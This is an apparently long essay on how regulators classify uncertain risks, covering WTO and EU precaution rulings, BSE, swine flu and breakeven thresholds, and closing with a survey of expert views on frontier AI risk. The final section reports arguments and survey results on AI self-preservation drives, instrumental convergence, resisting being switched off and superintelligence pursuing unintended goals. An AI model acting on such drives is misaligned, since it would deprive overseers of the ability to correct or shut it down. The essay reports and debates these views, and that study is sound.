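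Boobis had also taken part in JECFA's work on the hormones, which the EU was challenging. The Appellate Body held that the panel had compromised its impartiality by consulting him and another expert with the same connection. The same regress arises here, because judges can't evaluate a hormone study without experts, and somebody has to choose those experts.

The panel had also ruled that a country's chosen level of protection is irrelevant to whether the evidence is sufficient. The Appellate Body partly disagreed. It said that judging sufficiency must remain "a rigorous and objective process", but that a country which wants more protection may need different research. Arithmetic supports the second point. If a study of *n* people finds no case of an illness, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in *n*. A study of 3,000 people with no cases would satisfy a country that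 tolerates 1 case in 1,000, but a country that tolerates only 1 in 100,000 would need a study of 300,000. Two governments can therefore agree on what a study found and still have good reasons to put the risk in different classes.

The Appellate Body did not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful, because the panel's findings were too limited for it to complete the analysis. The WTO (2008) recorded that the EU called the report one of the most important rulings so far when members adopted it, although EU exporters still faced sanctions. The following year, after more than a decade of arguing about the evidence, the United States and the EU settled the matter by negotiating a deal that gave hormone-free beef better access to the European market.

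### Later cases

A later dispute under the same rules concerned South Korea's restrictions on Japanese seafood after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A WTO panel found in 2018 that the restrictions did not qualify under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body set that finding aside in 2019 because the panel had exceeded its mandate by ruling on the point.

In the EU, some litigants have complained of too little precaution. Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance in 2007 to annul the approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, discusses a case in which activists on trial in France invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that they had acted to warn shoppers about glyphosate, another weedkiller. The Court of Justice found no reason in 2019 to doubt the validity of the EU's pesticide rules. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat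 to Blaise* (2020) criticises the "quantitative threshold" approach that EU judges have taken in such challenges. It argues that the approach is legally sound but can't do justice to the precautionary principle. Expert C's estimate illustrates the problem, since its range falls on both sides of almost any threshold.

Judges have been stricter about procedure. In 2018 the General Court upheld restrictions on three insecticides that may harm bees but struck down most of the restrictions on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their effects.

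### Can judges avoid the scientific question?

The following table estimates how a ban on the jacket coating would fare under the two tests, supposing that both applied to it.

| What scientists know about the coating | EU precautionary principle | WTO Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | The ban probably fails as conjecture | The ban fails, because no information indicates a risk |
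| Short tests suggest liver damage but allow no estimate | The ban can stand if the authority examined the evidence carefully | The ban can stand provisionally while the country seeks better evidence |
| Long tests support several competing estimates | The ban can stand if the authority reasonably finds the risk unacceptable | Article 5.7 doesn't apply; the ban needs a risk assessment, which may follow a respected minority |

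The first row is troubling because it rewards a manufacturer for not testing its product. Legislators can prevent this by requiring approval before sale, as the EU did for feed additives. The company then has to produce the evidence before it can earn anything from the coating.

In the other two rows, judges ask an easier question than the disputed one: whether a careful authority could have reached its conclusion, or whether a competent scientist has identified a serious gap. The toxicologist who trusts the rat tests might answer yes to both and still think the other toxicologist is wrong. This helps break the circle, but it fails where experts deny one another's competence, as A and B do. It also gives governments wide discretion, because a ministry that wants to protect its farmers can usually find one respected scientist who thinks the evidence is too weak.

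The WTO has another advantage over a national regulator because it doesn't have to put a risk in the same class for the whole world. It can let the EU treat a hormone as an uncertain risk while the United States treats it as a well-understood one. The regulator in charge of the coating, however, has to decide whether the jackets stay in its own country's shops.

Review dates are meant to stop a weak classification from becoming permanent. The Appellate Body said that insufficiency of evidence is "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one". That suits a dispute that a two-year rat study could settle, but it fits less well with Renn's view that research can't remove every kind of uncertainty. If the coating causes liver disease only after 15 years, the evidence will have the same gap at a two-year review. The Appellate Body accepted that a country must look for new information but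 can't guarantee results, so a provisional measure may last as long as the research remains inconclusive. The EU revisited its ban on antibiotics in animal feed and extended it to all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006, but its provisional ban on the five hormones was still in force more than twenty years after it began.

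## Can the cost of a wrong class justify a provisional one?

Under WTO rules a country may act provisionally while the evidence is weak, but its government still needs some reason to prefer precaution to ordinary treatment. One proposal is to compare how bad it would be to choose each one wrongly. The regulator in charge of the jacket coating would then choose the option that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong, and could do so while toxicologists still disagreed about the rat tests.

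### The threshold

Suppose that the regulator has only two routes to choose from. On the ordinary route, the jackets stay in the shops under standard limits. Under precaution, the regulator contains the coating. Suppose also that the coating is either seriously harmful or not, and let p be the probability that it is. Each route can turn out to be a mistake:

- If the regulator contains a harmless coating, society bears a needless cost, C, which includes lost sales and wet hikers.
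- If a seriously harmful coating takes the ordinary route, society suffers an extra loss, L, compared with what would have happened under precaution.

The ordinary route is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Precaution is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Precaution is therefore better when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, which means

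p > C/(C + L).

In this example, the manufacturer's scientist puts p at 2% and an environmental group puts it at 40%. The table shows what each would expect the two routes to cost, in millions of euros.

| C | L | Threshold | Expected costs if p is 2% | Expected costs if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1% | Ordinary 19.8, precaution 9.8 | Ordinary 396, precaution 6 |
| 110 | 990 | 10% | Ordinary 19.8, precaution 107.8 | Ordinary 396, precaution 66 |

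In the first row, both sides should choose precaution, although one thinks the danger is twenty times as likely as the other does. In the second row, precaution would do more harm, perhaps because rescue workers have no other waterproof clothing, so only the side with the higher estimate should choose it. The two sides need to settle their dispute over the probability p only when the threshold for precaution lies between their estimates.

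This is a form of breakeven analysis. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, a law-journal reply on the method, compares it to buying a ticket. The buyer doesn't know how good the experience will be but can still compare the price with a plausible range of benefits.

The method helps less when the estimates are very far apart. In the industrial process example, expert A's lowest figure was 0.05% and B's highest was 95%. L would have to be more than about 2,000 times C for every figure in A's range to favour precaution, and C would have to be more than 19 times L for every figure in B's range to favour the ordinary route. Between those ratios, some of the experts' figures favour precaution and others favour the ordinary route.

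### Agreeing on p but not on the evidence

The two toxicologists who put the risk at 2 in 100 get the same answer from the formula because it has no term for the quality of the evidence. Both would contain the coating if the threshold were 1%, and neither would if it were 10%. The regulator can therefore make its immediate decision without ruling on whether ninety days was long enough.

The two toxicologists also disagree about the value of a longer study. In the second row of the table, both would choose the ordinary route, at an expected cost of 19.8 million. The one who trusts the rat tests thinks a longer study would leave her estimate between 1% and 3%, well below the threshold, so it is worth nothing to her. The other thinks there is a 4% chance that it would raise her estimate to 40% and a 96% chance that it would lower it to about 0.4%, which average out at 2%. She would switch to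 precaution if her estimate rose to 40%, and the chance to switch cuts her expected cost from 19.8 million to 6.6 million. She should be willing to pay up to 13.2 million for the study, provided that the coating does little harm during the study.

A second-order dispute may have little effect on the route chosen today but a large effect on how much to spend on research and on keeping the ability to change course.

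### Where the arithmetic runs out

People may dispute C and L as strongly as p. The manufacturer knows most about its lost sales but has reason to exaggerate them, and L depends on what clean river water or a healthy liver is worth. If C could be anything from 10 to 110 million and L anything from 490 to 990 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 18%. The environmental group would choose precaution at any threshold in that range, but the manufacturer's scientist would choose it only at thresholds near the bottom.

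Assessors can also distort the result by overstating the probability out of caution. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against the many philosophers and statisticians who think assessors should weigh the consequences of error when they adopt a model or a number. The threshold method needs a value-neutral p whether or not that defence holds for risk assessment in general, because C and L already cover those consequences. If assessors believe that p is 0.5% but report 1.5% to be safe, the harm from a missed danger is counted twice, and a regulator with a 1% threshold will choose precaution even though the assessors' actual estimate is below it.

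Some people will refuse to give a value for p. The third expert on the industrial process, whose range ran from 0.1% to 90%, might say that any single figure would be invented. They could instead use a rule that doesn't depend on probability, and choose the route whose worst mistake causes the smaller loss. That loss is C under precaution and L on the ordinary route, so the rule leads to precaution whenever L is greater than C. The formula gives the same result when p is 50%. Anyone who uses the rule because p is unknown has therefore acted as if p were 50%, and the manufacturer's scientist can fairly object.

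Hazards also vary in severity. The economist Talbot Page used a similar two-way split, in which a substance either causes cancer or doesn't, to argue that society should balance the costs of the two errors. The US National Academies call this a useful illustration but note that actual problems are rarely so clear-cut. If the coating causes only a mild illness and L is 50 million, then with C at 10 million the threshold is 17% instead of 1%. A 2% estimate falls between those thresholds, so the regulator has to know which illness it refers to.

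The biggest limitation for a screening board is that the threshold applies to a choice between two routes, and the board has four classes. With four classes, a board can make twelve different errors, each with its own cost, and some of the costs are hard to put in money. If a board treats a dispute over values as "complex", it wrongly leaves out the public, and nobody knows what that costs per year. The classes also don't run from less to more cautious, since a citizens' jury might be more lenient than a panel of toxicologists. A regulator can use the threshold to decide whether to contain the coating for now, but not to decide whom to invite to the discussion.

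### BSE before March 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British government vets identified in 1986. In 2000 the official BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported that for ten years the government had told people that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, and that they had probably caught BSE. By September 2000 more than 80 people had developed the variant.

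The government's three assurances belong to different classes. "There is no evidence of transmission" is compatible with an uncertain risk, because an absence of evidence may mean only that nobody has looked for long enough. "It is safe to eat beef" is a statement about a well-understood risk. According to The Independent, the Inquiry found that the vast majority of those involved believed "subjectively" that BSE did not threaten human health. Many of them could also see, objectively, that there was a potential risk.

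Their low estimate of p may have been reasonable when they made it. In 1989 a scientific working party told the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it did. In the formula, p was small and L was huge. If L was 100 times C, precaution was the better choice for anyone who put p at 1% or more, so an official could have thought BSE 98% likely to be harmless to humans and still have supported strict measures. The Inquiry's recommendations follow the same reasoning. According to the Health Foundation, a health charity, the Inquiry advised the government to take reasonable precautions even when a risk to humans seems unlikely.

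Britain did stop farmers feeding cattle with the remains of other ruminants in 1988, and in 1989 it banned the most suspect offal from human food. But enforcement was weak for years, and people who thought the danger imaginary plausibly took less trouble over the rules. If so, the label did harm even though the right measures were law. In a 2001 Commons debate, a speaker complained that policy had sometimes lagged behind the science and that the official line left no room for other views (Hansard, 2001).

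The Independent reported that the Inquiry also warned advisory committees against softening a risk assessment for fear of alarming the public. Softening an assessment makes p too low, while MacGillivray worries about p being too high. In both cases, assessors should report what they believe and let ministers answer for the rest.

However, one disaster can't show that precaution is usually right. Officials may have correctly dismissed several other unlikely threats in the same years, and those decisions would be less visible because governments don't hold public inquiries into diseases that didn't spread.

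### How often are alarms false?

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, examines the opposite mistake. It builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation.

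A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose it. Hansen and Tickner checked each of the 88 cases against the conclusions of international scientific bodies, then national ones, and then the journals, and found that only four qualified.

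| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were a swine flu vaccination programme, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. The philosopher Daniel Steel makes a similar historical argument in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, where he compares the many harms that followed from too little precaution with the relatively few cases of too much.

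Four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 are cases that critics complained about, and nobody knows how many precautionary measures they were drawn from. The 32 open cases matter even more. If all of them turn out to be real risks, false positives will make up 4 of the 64 cases in the first, second and last rows, or 6%. If all of them turn out to be harmless, the figure will be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Contested risks belong to this open group almost by definition, because Hansen and Tickner tended not to count a case as a false positive when scientific panels disagreed about it. BSE was still in the group seventeen years after Dorrell's announcement.

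Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks the count of real risks is also too high. He welcomes the attempt to measure false alarms but argues that the 2007 study labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. This objection is serious because it could explain why the search found so few false alarms. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network calls the Agency's report "highly political", which is a weaker complaint because a political report can still contain a correct count. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

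### A false alarm that may have been a good decision

The swine flu case has enough figures to try out the formula. In January 1976, a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the Spanish flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner, the White House budget office asked in its briefing for President Ford how likely the disease was to return, how bad an epidemic would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with the proposed response. The first question is about p, the second is about L, and the third leads into a second-order dispute.

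President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population for $135 million. Flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. The government would pay for the vaccine whether or not the flu came, so the programme was worth its cost if the probability of a pandemic exceeded that cost divided by the damage the vaccine would prevent. If the vaccine would have prevented all the damage, that threshold is about 2% for a pandemic like 1957's and 3.5% for one like 1968's. If it would have prevented half, the threshold is about twice as high.

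The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The vaccinations cost about $124 million, and the lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. With this higher total, the threshold rises to between 3% and 6%, still assuming a fully effective vaccine and leaving out the illness it may have caused. Hansen and Tickner say that even in hindsight it is not obvious that Ford was wrong. The calculation supports this view, despite the false alarm, if the experts of 1976 could reasonably have put the chance of a pandemic above that threshold, at 10%, say.

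But this compares mass vaccination only with doing nothing. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some officials thought this would be too slow, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Still, storing the vaccine would have let the government decide later whether to use it, while 40 million vaccinations could not be undone.

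### What makes a class provisional?

A regulator that assigns a class for the time being should decide five things at the start:

- the default, meaning how to treat the hazard while the dispute lasts;
- who has to produce evidence to change it, and what evidence would be enough;
- which events would trigger a change of class;
- when the class expires;
- how to undo the measures that come with it.

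Of these, general declarations usually supply only the default. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which *Precautions & nature* quotes, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government that accepts this has one less excuse for delay, but it still doesn't know who must prove what or when a measure should end. It also can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of L. The threshold is one way to choose a default. Another is to adopt the stricter class until somebody rules out the danger, as some AI developers do with new models.

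The burden of proof should fall on whoever can get the missing evidence most cheaply, which for the coating is the manufacturer. The burden must also be possible to meet, so the regulator might ask the manufacturer to pay an independent laboratory to run a two-year study and report every result.

Triggers work best when the parties agree on them before they see any results. Suppose the threshold for precaution is 10%. The manufacturer's scientist puts p, the probability that the coating is seriously harmful, at 2%, and the environmental group puts it at 40%, so they want different routes. Both accept a new test that detects a seriously harmful coating 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the result is positive, the scientist's estimate should rise to about 27% and the group's to 92%, so both favour precaution. If it is negative, their estimates should fall to about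 0.2% and 7%, and both favour the ordinary route. The test would settle the class even though the two sides would still disagree widely about p. A trigger therefore needs a test whose reliability both sides accept. The ninety-day rat test wouldn't work for the toxicologists, because they disagree about how often it would miss slow damage.

The expiry date of a provisional class should depend on how long the evidence will take to collect. Three years might suit a coating if the study needed to classify it takes two. If the suspected illness develops slowly, the regulator would need to rely on an early sign, such as liver enzymes in the blood, instead of waiting for the illness itself.

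*Emerging Risks*, a 2014 paper by Renn, recommends precautions that keep a technology's opportunities open while making its consequences limited and at least partly reversible. Renn warns that nobody can maintain this balance forever. Decision makers should identify in advance the point after which intervention would no longer work, and be ready to act more decisively before it. If the coating stays in rivers for decades, each year of sales brings that point closer. Containment can also be hard to undo, because the factory may close and its chemists may find other jobs. The regulator should ask how reversible each route is.

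### Defaults that harden

A sceptic might object that once a default is in place, people arrange their lives around it and then defend it. The United States began to require a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977, after the sweetener had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists gradually concluded that the mechanism was probably irrelevant to humans, but Congress didn't remove the warning until 2000. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and American regulators approved one kind after another from 1983, but many shoppers still didn't want it even after regulators had changed its class.

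Hansen and Tickner regard innovation as a benefit of precaution, because strict rules can let new firms displace old ones. They may be right, but a provisional ban also gains wealthy supporters this way. A company that has built a factory to make a replacement coating, for example, will not welcome a study that finds the original safe.

The ordinary route also becomes harder to change over time, and probably does so faster. Each season there are more jackets, and more jobs and shops that depend on them, and officials who have promised the public for years that a product is safe will find it humiliating to change their minds. Since the regulator must have some default, the objection is a reason to build in ways of changing it, but it doesn't favour either route. *Reflections*, a chapter of a study of the swine flu programme, puts planning for programme reviews first among its lessons for the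 health secretary.

What happens on the expiry date matters more than the date. The manufacturer gains by delaying the study if containment automatically lapses, while the maker of the replacement gains by disputing every result if it continues. The regulator could instead make the outcome disfavor whoever is holding up the evidence, so that containment continues if the manufacturer hasn't finished its study and lapses if the manufacturer has finished but the regulator hasn't read it.

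These arrangements won't defeat a powerful constituency. They do give its opponents a fixed day on which the government has to explain itself.

### Scoring each property separately

A regulator could also draw up a profile that scores the coating on each property, and attach a measure to each score, instead of labelling the coating as mainly complex or mainly uncertain.

| Property | Score | Do the parties agree? | Measure |
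|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence in water | High | Yes | Capture waste water at laundries |
| Interacting causes | Medium | Yes | Expert panel on detergents |
| Quality of the liver evidence | Good or poor | No | Longer study by a laboratory both sides accept |
| Conflict over values | Medium | Yes | Citizens' jury |

Nobody has to say which property is dominant, and the dispute affects only one row while work begins on the other three. This approach suits polluted city air, which seemed to fit three labels at once.

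The drawback is that the disputed row often determines whether the jackets stay on sale. The two toxicologists could agree on every other row and still need a decision on containment. Profiles are also harder to use than labels. Four properties with three possible scores each make 81 profiles, too many for inspectors or the public to learn. An agency that simplifies them by adding up the scores has to decide how much each row counts, which reopens the argument about dominance. A profile describes a risk better than a class does, but gives less guidance on how to act. It is most useful as the record on which a board bases a provisional class, because a later board could see which score had changed.

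### Measures that suit every class

The other alternative is to start with measures the parties would support under any label. Renn's monitoring compromise for boards that can't agree is one example, and the treatment of nitrites in cured meat is another. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have exchanged one danger for another. Hansen and Tickner report that in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the harmful chemicals. People who thought the cancer risk slight could accept the change because the meat was still protected against botulism, as could those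 who thought the risk grave, because the new recipe was a large improvement on the old one.

A regulator can use the threshold to find such measures. Suppose that capturing waste water from the coating costs 0.5 million euros whether or not the coating is harmful, and prevents 100 million euros' worth of damage if it is seriously harmful. The measure is then worthwhile to anyone who puts p above 0.5%, including both the manufacturer's scientist and the environmental group. The regulator could rank the possible measures by threshold and adopt every one whose threshold is below the lowest estimate of p among the parties.

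This is a good place to begin, because it takes little time and nobody has to concede anything. But the common measures can go only as far as the most sceptical party accepts. If expert A takes part and never goes above 0.2%, even the waste-water scheme is excluded. Expert B, who expects a disaster, would regard the remaining measures as trivial. The jackets or the industrial process would also continue in the meantime, so in the hardest cases somebody still has to choose a default in addition to the common measures.

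## How would AI optimists and pessimists classify frontier AI?

Experts A and B each claimed to know the chance of an industrial disaster, but their figures were far apart. People in the debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, disagree in the same way. They often state a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even insiders disagree, since LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research that led to today's models.

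One can infer how the optimists and pessimists would classify AI from how good they say the evidence is and what they want governments to do. None of them calls it simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous in the IRGC's sense.

### Two confident camps in one class

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if its makers used anything like present methods. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they don't write its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to pursue things that nobody intended and to have no use for people. They don't claim to know when or how this would happen. They compare it to an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule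 will go.

This makes superintelligence a simple risk by the IRGC's criteria. The consequence is obvious, people who accept the argument see little uncertainty, and hardly anyone disputes that human extinction would be bad. Renn warned that simple risks need not be small. This one would also be intolerable, so the response would be a ban instead of a safety standard. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most important thing was to "fully arrest" its development, according to openparliament.ca.

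LeCun's position implies the same class. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that engineers will be able to build safe goals into whatever replaces them, and that governments should regulate AI products but leave research alone. On this view the danger of extinction is well understood and negligible, and ordinary rules can deal with the other risks. He and Yudkowsky disagree completely about the size of the risk, but their positions fall in the same class because it depends on how well the risk is understood, and both claim to understand it.

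Some optimists agree with Yudkowsky that AI will become enormously powerful but, unlike him, welcome it. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a September 2026 newsletter essay, describes a bitter dispute in Washington between people who want to slow AI down before it kills everyone and accelerationists, who want to reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological progress, as soon as possible. Evidence that AI is improving quickly should therefore worry someone who relied on LeCun's argument, but it would please an accelerationist.

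### Normal but unpredictable

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, because companies need decades to build products around a new ability and reorganise their work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to electricity and called existential threats a valid concern.

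Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, the most speculative danger they discuss. They doubt it because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

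Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can put a similar number on AI risk. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the cards, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable records or model. They had already made this case in a July 2024 essay, listed in *At a glance* as "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom).

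This closely matches Renn's definition of an uncertain risk. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't foresee. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

### Leaving the range open

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. It also treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in AI development as plausible before 2030. This nearly matches the description of the uncertain class, although the report leaves the choice of policy to governments.

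*Radical Optionality* bases a policy on similar premises. It assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and "profound uncertainty" about what such systems could do and how to govern them. It also holds that a technology with such serious military uses will need some government oversight in any case. It concludes that governments should now build the capacity to act, to keep their options open, because waiting for experts to agree has risks of its own.

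In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) classify AI as a complex system, like financial markets and electricity networks. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which tasks it will learn. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. Kolt and colleagues add that many products now depend on the same few models, so one defect can spread widely.

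Their account fits two classes, complex and uncertain. They describe interacting causes, which make a risk complex, but they also speak of "deep uncertainty" and argue that officials who wait to understand AI properly may be too late to act. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early on, when information is poorest.

| Position | Premise | Implied class | Policy |
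|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence made by present methods would kill everyone | Simple and intolerable | Worldwide halt |
| LeCun | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and engineers can make their successors safe | Simple and acceptable | Rules for products, freedom for research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads over decades, and nobody can give a meaningful probability of catastrophe | Uncertain | Resilience, without limits on who has powerful AI |
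| International AI Safety Report 2026 | The evidence allows a wide range of outcomes | Uncertain | None recommended |
| *Radical Optionality* | AI may transform society within ten years, in unknown ways | Uncertain | Build government capacity now |
| Kolt and colleagues | AI systems have many interacting parts and develop unexpected abilities | Complex and uncertain | Early action, revised as conditions change |

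### Who would reject the "uncertain" label?

A board that called frontier AI uncertain would satisfy neither confident camp. LeCun could complain that the board was holding back useful research because of a danger that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that small, carefully monitored steps make sense only if people survive their first serious mistake and can learn from it.

The label would suit pessimists better than optimists, though. It would move frontier AI from ordinary product rules to precaution, the opposite of what LeCun wants. Yudkowsky and Soares would get some restrictions, which is less than they want but more than they have now. They also don't need to convince a government that extinction is nearly certain, because a minister who puts the chance at 5% might support a halt, given what is at stake. Pessimists therefore have a tactical reason to accept the label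 even if they think it understates what they know, while confident optimists have strong reason to fight it.

Both camps are also confident about machines that don't exist. Expert A, by contrast, could point to drawings of the safety valves. LeCun predicts that engineers will make human-level AI safe, but he also says nobody yet knows how to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to systems trained in roughly the present way, so a new training method would reopen the question. An outsider who notices this may well prefer the uncertain class, but would then be siding with Narayanan and Kapoor about what theory can establish.

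### Resilience without containment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they don't treat it as a simple risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, on a slide for a World Bank event, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." That answer is optimistic, but his reasons for distrusting probabilities fit the uncertain class.

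For this class of risk, Renn pairs resilience with containment, so that a regulator both prepares for surprises and restricts the hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as separate approaches and would accept only resilience. They think precaution suits AI badly because the risks are so hard to identify before release. They also think that limiting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because if thousands of businesses rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit it everywhere. Finally, they object on principle to the state limiting people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

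Their use of "resilience" is also broader than Renn's. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, includes better screening of synthetic DNA orders under the term. Renn would call that robustness, because it protects against a known threat, and he recommends robustness for complex risks. So favouring "resilience" is weak evidence of which class someone has in mind. Their statements about the quality of the evidence are a better guide.

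People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology can still support the same policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is *not* normal. It argues that if adversaries are gaining extraordinary abilities, a country should not slow down its own defences.

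Narayanan and Kapoor allow for being wrong. They divide resilience measures into four groups and expect the first three, which include early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, to help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes releasing models openly, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue that group cautiously and have governments prepare to change course if AI's trajectory changes. In effect, this gives AI a provisional class, but someone would still have to specify which events count as a change of trajectory. Openly released models are also hard to withdraw because other people already have copies.

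### What divides the experts?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 invited by email. Most of those invited had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable.

The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with four of his statements, followed by average scores on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

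| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

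The groups are surprisingly close on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but much further apart on whether people could switch it off. This suggests that they disagree less about how AI will behave than about how well people will be able to control it.

If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both. Those people presumably take catastrophe seriously but find the warnings exaggerated, so not everyone who thinks the risks are overstated is a confident optimist.

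The sample is small, however. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. People with strong views about AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read about it. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, and their opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people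 reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect.

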